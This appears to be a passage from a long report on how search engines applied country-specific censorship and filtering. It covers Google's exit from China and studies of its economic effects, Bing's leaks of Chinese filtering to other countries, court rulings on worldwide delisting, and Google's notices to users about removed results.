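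When countries have different official names for a place, Google shows people in each country their own official name and shows people elsewhere both. The German broadcaster DW reported this general rule when the United States renamed the Gulf of Mexico. Google (2026) announced another such change in *How the GNIS Lake Ontario/Lake America name change in the U.S*, after the US register of place names adopted "Lake America" for Lake Ontario. Desai and Wilson (2026) reported in *Google maps changes Lake Ontario to ‘Lake America’ for U.S. users* that users in the United States see the new name, users in Canada see the old one, and users outside North America see both.

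Under this rule, the people with the least stake in the dispute get the fullest information. Someone in Portugal sees both names for the lake, while the Americans and Canadians who might argue about it each see only one. The borders shown on a map can also depend on the user's location. The Indian broadcaster NDTV relayed a Washington Post report that Google Maps showed Kashmir as fully Indian to users in India and as disputed to users elsewhere, including in Pakistan.

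A company could draw a country's claimed border and add a note that others dispute it, so that people on both sides would still know about the dispute. Google has done something like this in Google Earth, where a 17-line text box explained the status of Arunachal Pradesh, which India governs and China claims. Google's ordinary map had no such note. In many countries, however, maps that mention such a dispute are illegal.

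It is uncertain how much knowledge people lost because of these maps. Nearly all Indians presumably know that Pakistan claims Kashmir, whatever Google's maps show. The danger is probably greater for less famous disputes, such as the one over South Ossetia in Georgia, because a map may be all that a person ever sees on the subject. Soeller and colleagues feared that separate maps would aggravate nationalist disputes, but they recorded only what the maps showed, not what viewers believed.

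### How Google left China

Google's withdrawal took more than four years, and Google took only some of the steps itself. On 12 January 2010 it announced a large cyberattack from China, apparently aimed at its intellectual property and at information on Chinese human rights activists. It said it was no longer willing to censor google.cn and might have to close its Chinese operation. Four years of filtering search results had evidently not protected the company's other products. In the same announcement, Google complained that China had persistently blocked other websites, including its own YouTube, Google Docs and Blogger.

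On 23 March Google stopped filtering and began sending visitors from google.cn to its site in Hong Kong, where the law did not require censorship. On 30 March the Chinese government blocked Google's search sites in all languages, but the block was not continuous. Jiang and her colleague collected results from the Hong Kong site while in southern China in August 2011, and the colleague did so again from inside China in August 2012. Most of the searches worked. A search for a fatal hit-and-run by the son of a man named Li Gang, which had become a national scandal, returned nothing in either year and interrupted further searching for about five minutes. *Panda Games* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2018), a study of company announcements, is therefore wrong to say that Google search has remained blocked in mainland China since 30 March.

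On 30 June 2010 Google ended the automatic redirect, so mainland users had to go to the Hong Kong site themselves. From 2012 it closed specialized services such as its Chinese music search. On 1 June 2014 a complete block suddenly cut people in China off from Google and all its affiliated services, as Zheng and Wang describe in a 2020 summary of their research on inventors.

Most of Google's Chinese users had already left by then. Estimates of its market share in 2009 range from about a third to 40 percent. According to the research firm Analysys International, the share fell from 29 percent in 2010 to 5 percent in 2012 and 1.7 percent in 2013. Its users moved to Chinese search engines. In August 2013 Baidu had 63 percent of the market, 360 Search 18 percent and Sogou 10 percent. The government also sponsored search engines. One of them, Jike, which belonged to the Communist Party newspaper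 People's Daily, attracted few users and had to merge with another.

### What happened to economists' research

Google's exit interests economists because it resembles an experiment. Google left after a dispute over hacking and censorship, which had nothing to do with how well Chinese scientists or companies were performing. But comparing their performance before and after 2010 would also include the effects of everything else that changed in those years. Researchers have therefore used difference-in-differences, which estimates an event's effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one.

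Hussinger and Palladini (2024), in *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation*, applied this method to academic economists. They followed 1,141 economists at mainland Chinese universities and 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan, where Google remained available, from 2007 to 2017. The average number of citations to the mainland economists' work was 44% lower after Google's exit than before, compared with a 25% drop for those in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

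The mainland economists had lost 44 points. But economists who could still use Google had lost 25, perhaps partly because newer papers have had less time to collect citations. The method subtracts one change from the other:

(56 − 100) − (75 − 100) = −44 + 25 = −19

The estimated effect of the exit is therefore a loss of 19 points, about a quarter of the 75 points that the mainland economists would have had if they had followed the comparison group. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the exit. Nobody can observe that, but Hussinger and Palladini checked the period before the exit and found that the groups had moved in parallel.

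In their full model, which also adjusts for lasting differences between economists and for general conditions in each year, the loss was 28 percent of publications and 30 percent of citations, with credit for each paper divided among its co-authors. The percentages are large because most economists publish little. In absolute terms, the average economist lost 0.08 of a paper and two citations a year.

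Several details suggest that lost access to information was the cause. Among economists with foreign co-authors, who could still learn about new work from colleagues abroad, publications fell by 20 percent and citations by 22 percent. Both measures fell by close to 40 percent among the quarter of economists whose earlier papers had the highest impact, perhaps because people working closest to the frontier have the greatest need to know about new discoveries. In a survey of almost 800 Chinese researchers by the journal Nature shortly before the exit, more than 80 percent said they used Google to find academic papers.

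The timing fits less well. The loss appeared in 2011, but many papers published that year must have been finished or nearly finished before Google became hard to reach. Hussinger and Palladini suggest that authors still needed Google to respond to reviewers' requests for changes. That would explain some delays, but late revisions seem unlikely to account for much of a 28 percent fall. The effect also faded over time, even though access to Google became much worse in 2014.

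The comparison group is another weakness. Hussinger and Palladini call it "second best" because the exit affected the whole country, so no economists in exactly the same conditions kept their access. Any other change that affected only mainland universities would look like an effect of Google's exit. They also included only economists who had published both before and after 2010 and had stayed in the same region, so the results do not cover people who gave up research or moved abroad.

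### Inventors and investors

Other researchers have used the exit to study companies and markets. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, examined how well Chinese firms innovated, while Zheng and Wang studied individual inventors. Xu, Xuan and Zheng (2021), in *Internet searching and stock price crash risk*, and Wang and colleagues, in "Panda Games", studied the stock market. The researchers differ in whom they count as affected and when they think the loss occurred.

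| Study | Date of the loss | Affected group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussinger and Palladini | 2010 | Economists in mainland China | Economists in Hong Kong and Taiwan |
| Kong and colleagues | 2010 | Chinese firms that relied on foreign knowledge | Chinese firms that relied on it less |
| Zheng and Wang | June 2014 | Inventors in mainland China | Inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore |
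| Xu and colleagues | 2010 | Chinese firms that people often looked up on Google | Chinese firms that people seldom looked up there |
| Wang and colleagues | March 2010 | Chinese firms' announcements of foreign deals | Announcements of domestic deals |

Kong and colleagues found a large and lasting fall in both the amount and the quality of innovation at firms that relied on foreign knowledge. These firms also cited fewer foreign patents. The fall in citations is closer to direct evidence of lost knowledge than a fall in output, because citations show which earlier inventions the applicant or the examiner knew about. The effect was stronger at firms with few other sources of foreign information. Because the study compared Chinese firms with each other, a change in national policy that treated them all alike would not distort the result. However, firms that depend on foreign technology are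 also more exposed to trade disputes, foreign recessions and government campaigns to buy Chinese. If any of these hurt them after 2010, the estimated effect of Google's exit would include that damage.

Zheng and Wang studied how far inventors ventured from the knowledge they already had when looking for ideas. They used patents filed in the United States and matched each Chinese invention with similar ones from elsewhere in Asia. After China blocked Google in 2014, inventors in China drew on knowledge closer to what they already knew, and their inventions had less economic value. Nearly all the underlying material was still online, and someone who knew the address of a patent database could still open it. Zheng and Wang therefore argue that Google had not only saved inventors time but also helped them find and absorb knowledge in unfamiliar fields. The study's main weakness is its comparison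 with other countries, since China's economy and patent system changed in many ways after 2014 that those of Japan or Singapore did not. Inventors who file in the United States are also unusual, and probably had better foreign contacts than most.

The stock market studies are about people checking what companies tell them. Xu and colleagues measured crash risk, the danger that a share price suddenly collapses, which can happen when bad news that a company has concealed finally comes out. After Google left, crash risk rose by 19 percent for firms that people had often looked up on Google, relative to other firms. These firms' share prices also became 36 percent more sensitive to negative posts on the internet. Crash risk rose more where managers were more likely to be hiding something. Zheng, a co-author, suggested in RMIT's *Restricting internet searches causes stock market instability* that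 investors who could not search freely were less likely to discover that they had overvalued a company. But the two groups of firms already differed before Google left. Firms that attracted many Google searches were probably better known and had more dealings abroad, which might have made their shares riskier after 2010.

Wang and colleagues examined the announcements that listed companies had to make about important events between 2007 and 2014. They scored the tone of each one as the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, per 10,000 words. After Google's exit, announcements about foreign deals became more optimistic than those about domestic deals. Chinese investors had mostly used Baidu for domestic information and Google for foreign information, so they had lost their best means of checking claims about foreign deals. The researchers repeated the analysis with 200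 randomly chosen dates in place of the actual exit date and concluded that chance did not explain the result.

This study has the best comparison group of the five because many firms made both kinds of announcement, so their foreign announcements could be compared with their own domestic ones. Still, part of the gap arose because announcements about domestic deals became more pessimistic, which has no obvious connection to Google. Foreign deals may also really have improved, so the optimism doesn't prove deception. But Wang and colleagues also found that the more optimistic announcements let company insiders sell more shares at higher prices, and that the effect was weaker where a firm had foreign investors or was covered by analysts from foreign brokerages. Both findings suggest that managers exaggerated when they thought few people could check.

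### Did access end in 2010 or 2014?

The studies disagree about when people in China lost the use of Google, and this affects how much to believe them. If Google became practically unusable in 2010, most inventors had already lost it by 2014, and Zheng and Wang's results need another explanation. If it remained usable until 2014, the four studies that date the loss to 2010 may have measured something else.

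The dates can be partly reconciled, since 2010 and 2014 may both mark a real loss, but for different people. Google became unreliable in 2010, and most people switched to another engine within two years. But Jiang's study shows that someone determined to use Google still could, at least for most searches. Researchers and inventors had more reason than others to put up with the interruptions, and some of them may have kept using Google until the 2014 block made it impossible.

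If this account is right, economists should have suffered two losses, one after 2010 and another after 2014. But Hussinger and Palladini, whose data run to 2017, describe one sharp drop that faded. Perhaps most economists had found other ways to get papers by 2014, or perhaps something other than Google caused part of the drop after 2010.

The findings on local web filters also conflict. Some Chinese provinces run their own filters in addition to the national firewall, which should make it harder to get around the loss of Google. Kong and colleagues found a stronger effect on firms in those provinces, but Hussinger and Palladini found no difference for economists. Firms and universities may get around filters in different ways, but a result found in only one of the studies is weaker support for the shared explanation.

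Three of the studies found that outside sources of information softened the damage. Economists with foreign co-authors lost less, firms with few other sources of foreign information lost more, and managers exaggerated less when foreigners were watching. There would be less reason to expect this pattern if some unrelated event had caused the damage. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that losing Google deprived people in China of useful foreign knowledge, but not to rely on the exact percentages.

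### Losing a search engine and losing facts

All five studies measure what people produced or how markets behaved, not what anyone knew or believed before and after the exit. They mostly involve subjects the government had no wish to censor. An economist looking for a paper on exchange rates could no longer use Google to find it, because the dispute over political content removed the whole search engine. The studies are good evidence of this collateral loss, but they can't show whether people in China came to know less about their own government.

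The announcements studied in "Panda Games" come closest to shared knowledge in the full sense, which includes what people expect one another to be able to find. A manager who describes a deal in another country has to guess how many investors can check the description. If the findings are right, managers changed what they wrote when that guess changed, which also harmed investors who had never used Google, because the announcements they read were less careful.

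The exit is also a poor guide to the effects of filtering because Google was already filtering. The "before" period in the 2010 studies covers the years when Chinese users had the filtered google.cn and an unreliable google.com. The studies therefore estimate what people lost when they went from a partly censored Google to very little Google. They don't compare a censored Google with an uncensored one, which would be necessary to judge the harm of the filter itself.

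### Leaving or complying

For a company deciding whether to comply or leave, these studies are mainly useful for estimating how much leaving would harm users. Google's exit heavily affected people with ordinary professional needs, and the harm was much larger than one would guess given that the papers and patents were still online. This supports Google's 2006 argument that a censored service could be better for Chinese users than none, with better evidence than Google could offer at the time.

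The result applies most clearly to a company in Google's position, with about a third of the market and a main rival that was weak at finding foreign material. A company whose users could switch to an equally good service would do less harm by leaving. The findings about foreign co-authors and foreign analysts support this, since people with another source of information were partly protected.

Complying does a different kind of harm, which the studies do not measure. An economist could use google.cn to write good papers without ever finding an honest account of the Tiananmen Square killings. More papers do not make up for that missing account, so a company can't decide whether to comply by counting them. It also can't assume that complying will secure its access, as Google had learned when its other services were blocked.

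Google tried a third course when it redirected its mainland users to its Hong Kong site. It stopped censoring, kept offering search in Chinese, and left any blocking to the state. This made the censorship more visible, because mainland users could see listings for pages that then failed to open. But the Chinese government controlled the connection and could make the service as frustrating to use as it liked. Google's market share fell below 2 percent within about three years, so the uncensored results reached fewer people.

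After Google left, most Chinese users ended up on Baidu, which had hidden more than google.cn in the 2006 and 2008 tests, so the exit did not restore what google.cn had hidden. But a foreign search engine that stays does not necessarily show more than local ones. Microsoft stayed, and Citizen Lab's *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China* (2023) found that Bing hid more than Baidu on political subjects, despite having fewer censorship rules. Outsiders therefore have to keep testing whether a foreign company that complies still shows its users more than its local rivals do.

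## Did country filters stay inside the country?

A company that filters search results for one government usually says that people in other countries will see no difference. The case for complying depends on this, because a filter that China required doesn't benefit an American or a German. Leakage occurs when one country's restriction affects users in another. It can happen by accident, as it did on Microsoft's Bing, or because a court wants its order to apply everywhere. Users can also open another country's version of a search engine to see what their own leaves out.

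### The missing "tank man"

On 4 June 2021, the 32nd anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings, Bing's image search returned no results for "tank man". The phrase refers to the unidentified man famously photographed standing in front of a column of tanks near the square. Vice reporters got the empty page from an American connection, and users in France, Switzerland and other countries sent them the same result, according to *Bing Censors Image Search for 'Tank Man' Even in US*. The page displayed a suggestion to check the spelling or try different keywords, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Blacklist of Political Subjects on Bing in China Grows* (2024), so users had no indication that anyone had removed the pictures.

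The gap affected only image and video searches for "tank man". An ordinary web search for the phrase worked and showed thumbnails of the photograph. Gizmodo found that an image search for "Tank Man Tiananmen Square" returned many pictures. A general fault in image search would not behave like this, so the cause looks more like a rule triggered by particular words, the kind that Citizen Lab later documented on Bing in China.

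The missing results also affected people who didn't use Bing. Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, which take results from Bing, showed no pictures either, so people who had chosen a smaller search engine to avoid the large companies still got Microsoft's filter. AFP's *Famed Tiananmen Tank Man photo vanishes from Bing search engine* (2021) reported that Google displayed the photograph as usual.

Microsoft blamed "accidental human error". Its first repair was incomplete. Hours after the company acknowledged the problem, the search returned only pictures of tanks, according to The Business Standard's *Microsoft says error led to no matching Bing images*. The photographs came back later. AP's *Microsoft says ‘tank man’ image blocking due to human error* (2021) reported that Microsoft would not say what the error was or how many of Bing's developers worked in China. That January, the company had advertised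 for an engineer in China to lead a team working on Bing's image search.

Three years later, Bloomberg News reported that Microsoft had accidentally applied its Chinese filter worldwide. This fits the company's explanation and also explains why that phrase was blocked on that date, since Chinese censorship tightens around the anniversary. Bloomberg's sources also said that many of Bing's core engineers were in China and worked on both the Chinese and international versions. Nobody has shown that Chinese officials asked for the worldwide block, and Microsoft had little to gain from one that was certain to attract attention.

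An earlier complaint came in February 2014, when GreatFire accused Bing of censoring Chinese-language searches everywhere. Microsoft denied it, and said that Bing had mistakenly shown some users abroad a removal notice meant for China. AFP reporters then searched in Chinese, from outside China, for Liu Xiaobo, the jailed Nobel Peace Prize winner (*Microsoft denies Chinese-language Bing search censorship*, 2014). Six of the top ten results were government or state-media pages carrying the same long attack on him. Google's first page for the same search included Wikipedia, the New York Times and the BBC.

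Bing's ranking system could have produced this result without a filter. Most people who search in Chinese live in China, and a system that learns from their clicks, or from how many sites repeat a text, could rank state media first. But with or without a filter, a Chinese speaker in California would have seen much the same page. GreatFire's *Setting Bing's Broken Record Straight* traced complaints about Chinese-language image searches to 2009, when Microsoft also blamed an error.

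### A test of 100,000 names

The "tank man" incident lasted hours. In *Bada Bing, Bada Boom*, Citizen Lab researchers Knockel and Ruan (2022) looked for more persistent filtering by testing Bing's autosuggestions for people whose Wikipedia articles had received at least 1,000 views in September 2021. They tested 7,186 names in Chinese characters from Chinese Wikipedia and 97,698 names in English letters from English Wikipedia.

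For each name, the researchers typed three queries: the name without its last letter, the full name, and the full name followed by a space. If none of these produced a suggestion containing the name, it might have been censored or just obscure, so they counted it as censored only if Bing's own data showed at least 35 searches for it in that region over the previous six months. They ran the test in December 2021 from Toronto and from a server in Shaoxing, China, with Bing's region set to the United States, Canada or mainland China, and its language set to English or simplified Chinese.

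With Bing set to the United States and English, 32 names in Chinese characters met the definition of censored. Thirty belonged to people who were politically sensitive in China, mostly past and present Communist Party leaders. The names people search for in Chinese characters might mostly be political anyway, so Knockel and Ruan drew a random sample of 120 equally popular names that did get suggestions, for comparison.

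| Names in Chinese characters (US, English) | Censored | Sample of uncensored names |
|---|---|---|
| Politically sensitive in China | 30 | 11 |
| Other | 2 | 109 |
| Total | 32 | 120 |

Political names made up 30 of the 32 censored names (93.8 percent), but only 11 of the 120 uncensored names sampled (9.2 percent). If Bing had censored names without regard to politics, the chance of a difference this large would have been less than one in ten billion billion.

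Some press accounts misread the first percentage. Vice wrote that Bing had censored 93.8 percent of the political names, but the figure is the share of censored names that were political. Windows Central's *Microsoft Bing accused of censoring searches for Chinese politicians* reported it correctly. Dividing 30 by all 41 political names in the table would not give the share censored either, because the other 11 were sampled from a larger group of uncensored names that were popular enough to count. If that group had contained 1,000 names, about 92 would have been political, and Bing would have censored 30 of 122 political names, or about a quarter. Knockel and Ruan did not publish the group's real size, so the table shows that Bing treated political names differently but not what share of them it censored.

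The evidence for names in English letters required more analysis. Most of the 641 censored names in the American test belonged to pornographic performers and others associated with eroticism, and many of the rest contained a word that Bing blocked, such as the "Dick" in Dick Cheney. Only 11 were politically sensitive in China, including Xi Jinping and Li Wenliang, the doctor who warned colleagues about Covid-19 in Wuhan. They made up 1.7 percent of the censored names, compared with 0.8 percent of a sample of uncensored names, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

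Knockel and Ruan then compared only names in pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese in Latin letters, in case Bing was bad at suggesting such names. All eight censored pinyin names were political, compared with 18 of 120 uncensored ones. The odds of this happening by chance were about one in a million. They made this comparison after a broader one proved inconclusive. Extra comparisons make a chance finding more likely, but this result is strong enough that it would remain significant after a generous correction for them.

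Stronger evidence comes from a test in May 2022, when the researchers typed all 366 dates of the year into Bing in the form "june fourth". In the American version, and in the international version of Bing's Chinese site, 4 June was the only date that never appeared in its own suggestions. In the Canadian version, "june fourth" itself worked normally.

### Microsoft's reply, and the possible causes

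Before publishing, Citizen Lab (2022) asked Microsoft which laws or policies governed suggestions in each country, and whether developers in China made filtering decisions for users elsewhere. Microsoft told Vice that it had fixed "a technical error" that kept a small number of users from seeing some valid suggestions, but that it could not reproduce the researchers' other examples. It also said that suggestions depend largely on what local users search for, and that a missing suggestion does not mean the company has blocked it. Microsoft did not answer Vice's question about why the names of Chinese politicians were affected.

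Microsoft was right that a single missing suggestion proves nothing, which is why the researchers had set a minimum number of searches and drawn comparison samples. Microsoft did not explain why a technical error would affect Chinese political terms more than others. The researchers also tested dates the day after Microsoft replied to Citizen Lab, and "june fourth" was still missing, whatever the company had repaired.

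The cause remains uncertain. Knockel and Ruan compared Bing's suggestions across 41 combinations of region and language, and found that the American ones closely resembled the Chinese ones, so the two versions probably shared data. If Bing based its suggestions partly on searches in China, where censorship discourages some searches, American users might have stopped seeing names that Chinese users rarely typed. That could explain the loss of a dissident's name, but not Xi Jinping's, since people in China have no reason to avoid searching for their president. Staff in China might also have applied Chinese censorship rules to the American version by mistake, or failed to notice that names were missing. Knockel and Ruan found no direct evidence that Microsoft was trying to please the Chinese government, and the list of affected names changed over time in ways that suggest an accident in a complicated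 system.

The leak was also uneven. With the region still set to the United States but the language switched to simplified Chinese, only 5 of the 33 censored names in Chinese characters were political. With the region set to Canada, 30 of 39 were political when the language was English, and 39 of 47 when it was simplified Chinese. A deliberate worldwide ban is unlikely to have produced this pattern.

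Bing's suggestions steer people, even though anyone can still type a name that Bing does not suggest. Bing suggested the oddly hyphenated query "hillary clinton-age", which received 13,710 searches over about six months, compared with 10,212 for the same words with a space. When the Chinese government made Bing turn off suggestions in China for a month, the queries Bing had been suggesting about the Falun Gong, several of them hostile to the banned movement, disappeared from Bing's search data.

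The filter also affected people who never visited Bing's website, because Microsoft had built the suggestions into the Windows Start menu and its Edge browser. DuckDuckGo offered no suggestions for "xi" followed by a space. The company told Vice that it had no assets in China and that China had blocked it since 2014 for refusing to censor.

### A Canadian order for the whole world

Bing's leaks embarrassed Microsoft, but some courts have wanted their orders to apply outside their own country. The best-known example in search is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.* (2017). Equustek, a small Canadian computer hardware maker, accused a distributor called Datalink of stealing Equustek's trade secrets and passing off its own products as Equustek's. Datalink ignored a British Columbia court's orders, left the country and kept selling online. Google's search results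 were sending customers to Datalink, though Google was not accused of anything.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunctive Relief* (2017), Google at first removed more than 300 of Datalink's websites only from google.ca, its Canadian site. Equustek asked for wider removal, and in June 2014 the British Columbia court ordered Google to delist the websites worldwide. The trial judge gave two reasons, quoted in SCL's *Global Orders and Google Inc v Equustek Solutions Inc*. Most of Datalink's sales were to customers outside Canada, and the order would not work "even within Canada" unless it covered all of Google's sites. Canadians could switch from google.ca to google.com in a few seconds.

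In June 2017 the Supreme Court upheld the order by seven votes to two. Google had argued that a worldwide order violated comity, the respect that courts owe to other countries' laws. McMillan's *The New Frontier of Jurisdiction* explains that the majority called this concern "theoretical" because no country was likely to object to protecting a company's intellectual property. If the order made Google break another country's law, Google could ask the court in British Columbia to change the order.

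The two dissenting judges objected mainly that the order, which was supposed to last only until the case against Datalink came to trial, could in practice last indefinitely. It gave Equustek more than the company had asked for in that case, which left Equustek little reason to pursue a trial.

Google then went to court in California, as Yahoo had done over the French order of 2000. In November 2017 the US District Court for the Northern District of California blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States. Judge Edward Davila relied on Section 230, an American law that protects online services from liability for what other people publish. He reasoned that Datalink had supplied the content, and that punishing Google for failing to remove it would treat Google as the publisher, because removing content is something publishers do. He added that such orders threaten free speech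 on the global internet. But Equustek filed no opposition, so he heard only Google's side. He also did not rule on the First Amendment or on comity.

Google took this judgment back to British Columbia and asked the court to change the order. In 2018 the court refused. Proskauer's *California Court Enjoins Canadian Court’s Global De-Listing Order to Google* (2017) quotes its reasoning that restricting a company's exercise of its rights is different from requiring it to break the law. American law allowed Google to list Datalink's websites but did not require it to, so both judgments stood. Equustek could not enforce the order in the United States, but Google still did business in Canada, where a court could punish it for disobeying.

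The majority was probably right that few governments would object to this particular order. But a government could use the same reasoning to defend a demand that others did object to. Very few countries require a search engine to list anything, so a company can almost always obey a worldwide removal order without breaking a foreign law, which makes the Supreme Court's safeguard weaker than it sounds.

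### The right to be forgotten in France and beyond

The European Union's highest court faced the same question over privacy. In 2014 it had ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove certain results from searches for their name, for instance when the information is outdated and the public has no strong interest in it. The page stays online, and other searches can still find it. Google applied this right, which the press called the right to be forgotten, on its European sites, such as google.fr and google.de, but not on google.com.

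In 2015 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, ordered Google to delist such results on all its sites. As a compromise, Google offered to also hide them on google.com from anyone who appeared to be searching from the complainant's country, and it began doing so in March 2016. The CNIL considered this insufficient and fined Google 100,000 euros the same month. Google appealed, and the French court referred the case to the EU court.

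The CNIL argued that Google ran a single search engine with several web addresses, and that a right to privacy should not depend on where the person searching is. A Frenchwoman who applies for a job in New York can be hurt by what an American employer finds. Users can also get around location filters. Someone in Paris can appear to be elsewhere by using a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country.

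Google replied that no country should decide what people in another country can find. It argued that if France could impose its view of privacy on the world, less democratic governments could impose their rules too, and the internet would be only as free as its least free country. It also said that about 97 percent of French users already searched on a European version of Google, so the CNIL was asking the world to give up a great deal for a small gain in France. The court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, also worried that other countries would retaliate with global orders of their own.

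In September 2019, the judges in *Google v CNIL* ruled that EU law required Google to delist links only for the European Union. Google also had to take measures that would prevent users there from reaching the links through another version of the site, or at least seriously discourage them. The judges agreed with the CNIL that links visible abroad may do immediate and substantial harm to a European, and that worldwide delisting would protect that person most fully. But many countries do not recognise a right to delisting, or balance privacy against access to information differently, and EU lawmakers had not tried to settle that balance for the rest of the world. In March 2020 the French court cancelled the fine.

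*Google v CNIL* held that EU law does not require global delisting, but national regulators and courts could still order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information in a particular case. Nine days later, in a case about insults to an Austrian politician on Facebook, the same court held that EU law on online services did not prevent national courts from ordering worldwide removal of illegal posts.

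### From google.fr to detected location

For most of this period, users could get around Google's national filters by typing a different Google address. Someone in Paris who went to google.com and declined the redirect to google.fr saw results that the French site left out. In 2002, Harvard's Zittrain and Edelman used this method to compare the American, French and German results without leaving their own country.

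This made country-specific filtering easy to inspect but also easy to evade, and the ease of evasion had helped to justify the worldwide order in *Equustek*.

Google's compromise with the CNIL in 2016 changed this for the right to be forgotten. In October 2017 Google announced that, for other searches too, the web address would no longer determine which country's service a user received. Someone who travelled from Australia to New Zealand would get New Zealand's results on arrival, whichever Google site they opened. Google explained that about a fifth of searches relate to location and that people want local answers. It also used the change in court, telling the EU judges that it now automatically sent users to the version for the place they seemed to be searching from. In April 2025 Google announced that it would redirect its national addresses to google.com, which by then made little difference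 to the results.

Users could still choose another region in the settings, and Google displayed the detected country at the bottom of the page. But changing the region does not turn off every filter. Under the 2016 arrangement, a delisted link stays hidden from people in the complainant's country whichever version they use. To check for missing results, a user there needs a VPN or a friend abroad. They also need a reason to suspect that something is missing, and they no longer have the old addresses to remind them that other versions exist.

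Bing let users outside China select its Chinese version, but it allowed only the mainland region on Chinese connections. Knockel and Ruan could select the Chinese version from Toronto by changing a few characters in the web address. Bloomberg News had to use a VPN for a similar comparison in 2024, in which one reporter searched for the Tiananmen Square massacre as if from China and another searched from Britain. The British results began with Wikipedia's article on the protests and massacre, while nothing on the Chinese page referred to protesters or deaths.

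More accurate location filters therefore make it harder for the people inside them to notice the filtering or get around it. But they also help to keep one country's law from affecting users elsewhere, and they weaken the case for worldwide orders, because a judge no longer has to remove results from all of google.com to hide them from Canadian users. Accurate filters would not have settled *Equustek* entirely, because they would not have hidden the results from Datalink's customers in other countries.

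### Why some limits held

Google's French and German exclusions in 2002 mostly stayed within their own countries, because the search engine applied them only at the end, to one country's results. The exception was the Swiss site, presumably because somebody had applied the French list there too. Google's maps also kept their different borders separate, because the company deliberately drew a different version for each audience.

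Bing's suggestions shared much more across countries. The restriction on "june fourth" affected suggestions in the United States, which resembled China's, but not those in Canada, though neither the United States nor Canada required it by law. Changing the region in Windows from the United States to Canada brought back the suggestions for "xi j". The restrictions seem to have spread through connections inside Microsoft's software. Anything that two countries' versions have in common can carry a restriction from one to the other, and country-specific versions of AI models usually share their weights. The size of the filter probably mattered too, since staff have many more chances to make a mistake with a list of thousands of phrases that grows every June than with a short list of websites.

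Knockel and Ruan concluded more broadly that a platform cannot offer free speech to one group of users while heavily censoring another. They suggested that Microsoft either stop censoring in China or split Bing into two operations. The conclusion is too strong as a general rule, because Google's record in France and Germany shows that filtering for one country can stay in that country when the filter is small and applied last. It is more convincing for political censorship on the Chinese scale.

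Splitting a service by country would remove shared data and code, but the company could still apply one country's moderation practices in another. ByteDance runs Douyin in China and TikTok elsewhere, yet TikTok's moderators at one time had instructions to censor videos about Tiananmen Square. Apple applied mainland Chinese rules to the engravings that customers in Taiwan ordered on its products, although no law in Taiwan required this, and stopped after Citizen Lab reported it. Tencent's WeChat app censors only accounts registered with mainland phone numbers, but it scanned messages between foreign users to improve its censorship in China.

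How long a leak lasts depends heavily on how easy it is to notice. Bing's "tank man" pictures returned within hours, because the blank page was obvious and anyone could compare it with Google's. Xi Jinping's name was missing from Bing's American search suggestions in October 2021 and was still restricted in May 2022. Researchers had to test more than 100,000 names to show that politics was the reason.

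## Did users notice the filtering, and did they trust search less?

Researchers uncovered most of the filtering described so far by running thousands of comparisons, which ordinary users do not do. How much users knew about the filtering depended mainly on the notices the search engine displayed. At first it displayed none, and at one point it showed a warning before running the search.

### From silence to warnings

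In October 2002, people using Google's French and German sites saw no sign of a filter. Lower-ranked pages moved up to replace the missing ones, as Zittrain and Edelman recorded in two screenshots. Edelman told CBS News that users would not know a result had been excluded unless they compared the filtered and unfiltered lists side by side, and he suggested that Google put a placeholder where a result was missing.

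When the Church of Scientology used American copyright law to make Google remove some pages in April 2002, Google alerted searchers and linked to the church's letter. *Google Filters Sites in France and Germany* reports that a spokesman said the company was exploring ways to be equally open about removals under local laws. The company would not say how many sites it had removed.

A few years later, Google did notify its German users of removals. *The Politics of Internet Control and Delegated Censorship* (Seltzer, 2008) describes a search from Germany for photographs of Abu Ghraib prisoners on Rotten.com, a site known for gruesome pictures. Google told the user that it had removed 23 results for legal reasons and linked to an online archive of removal demands, where the user could read that a German regulatory body had reported the address as illegal. The regulator objected that the site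 glorified violence, but Google had delisted the whole site, including its political commentary. Seltzer wrote that Google was then the only major search engine to announce such removals.

The notice on google.cn was vaguer. A line on the results page said that Google had withheld some results in accordance with local laws, regulations and policies, but it did not name the pages or the law. Google could hardly have linked to an official order in most cases, because it had largely compiled the blocklist itself. Still, users could tell from the line that results were missing, and outsiders could record when it appeared. *According to Local Laws and Corporate Policies* did this for one of its two measures of filtering.

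Google's most specific notices came after it had stopped filtering for mainland users. In 2012 the national firewall was still breaking the connection whenever someone searched for certain words, and Google's *Better search in mainland China* (2012) announced a warning for those searches. Engineers in the United States had checked the 350,000 most popular queries in China to find the characters responsible. From 31 May, anyone in mainland China who typed 长江 (the Yangtze River) would see the second character highlighted and a warning that the search might break the connection. The user could continue anyway or edit the query, for example by typing "changjiang" in Latin letters.

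The character 江 is also the surname of the former president Jiang Zemin, which is presumably why it triggered the firewall. Google's announcement mentioned neither him nor censorship. The Associated Press (2012) noted that the company presented the change as a technical improvement, although the authorities had recently tightened the filters to suppress discussion of a scandal involving a rising Communist Party politician. The tighter filters had stopped searches for some restaurants and universities from working.

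These warnings identified the exact character that caused the trouble, which no other notice had done. They also made it easier to avoid the subject. People looking for the river could reword their search and still find what they wanted, but people who deleted the highlighted character from the former president's name were no longer searching for what they wanted to know.

The warnings lasted about six months. GreatFire's *Google Bows Down To Chinese Government On Censorship* traces what happened using the group's own test data. Within a day of the launch, the firewall blocked the file listing the characters. Google moved the file, and the firewall blocked the new address. Before the end of June, Google built the feature into its home page, so that China could not block the warnings without blocking Google. On 9 November, China blocked Google's search sites for less than 24 hours, and it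 was also slowing Gmail down. Between 5 and 8 December, Google switched off the warnings and deleted the help page that explained them.

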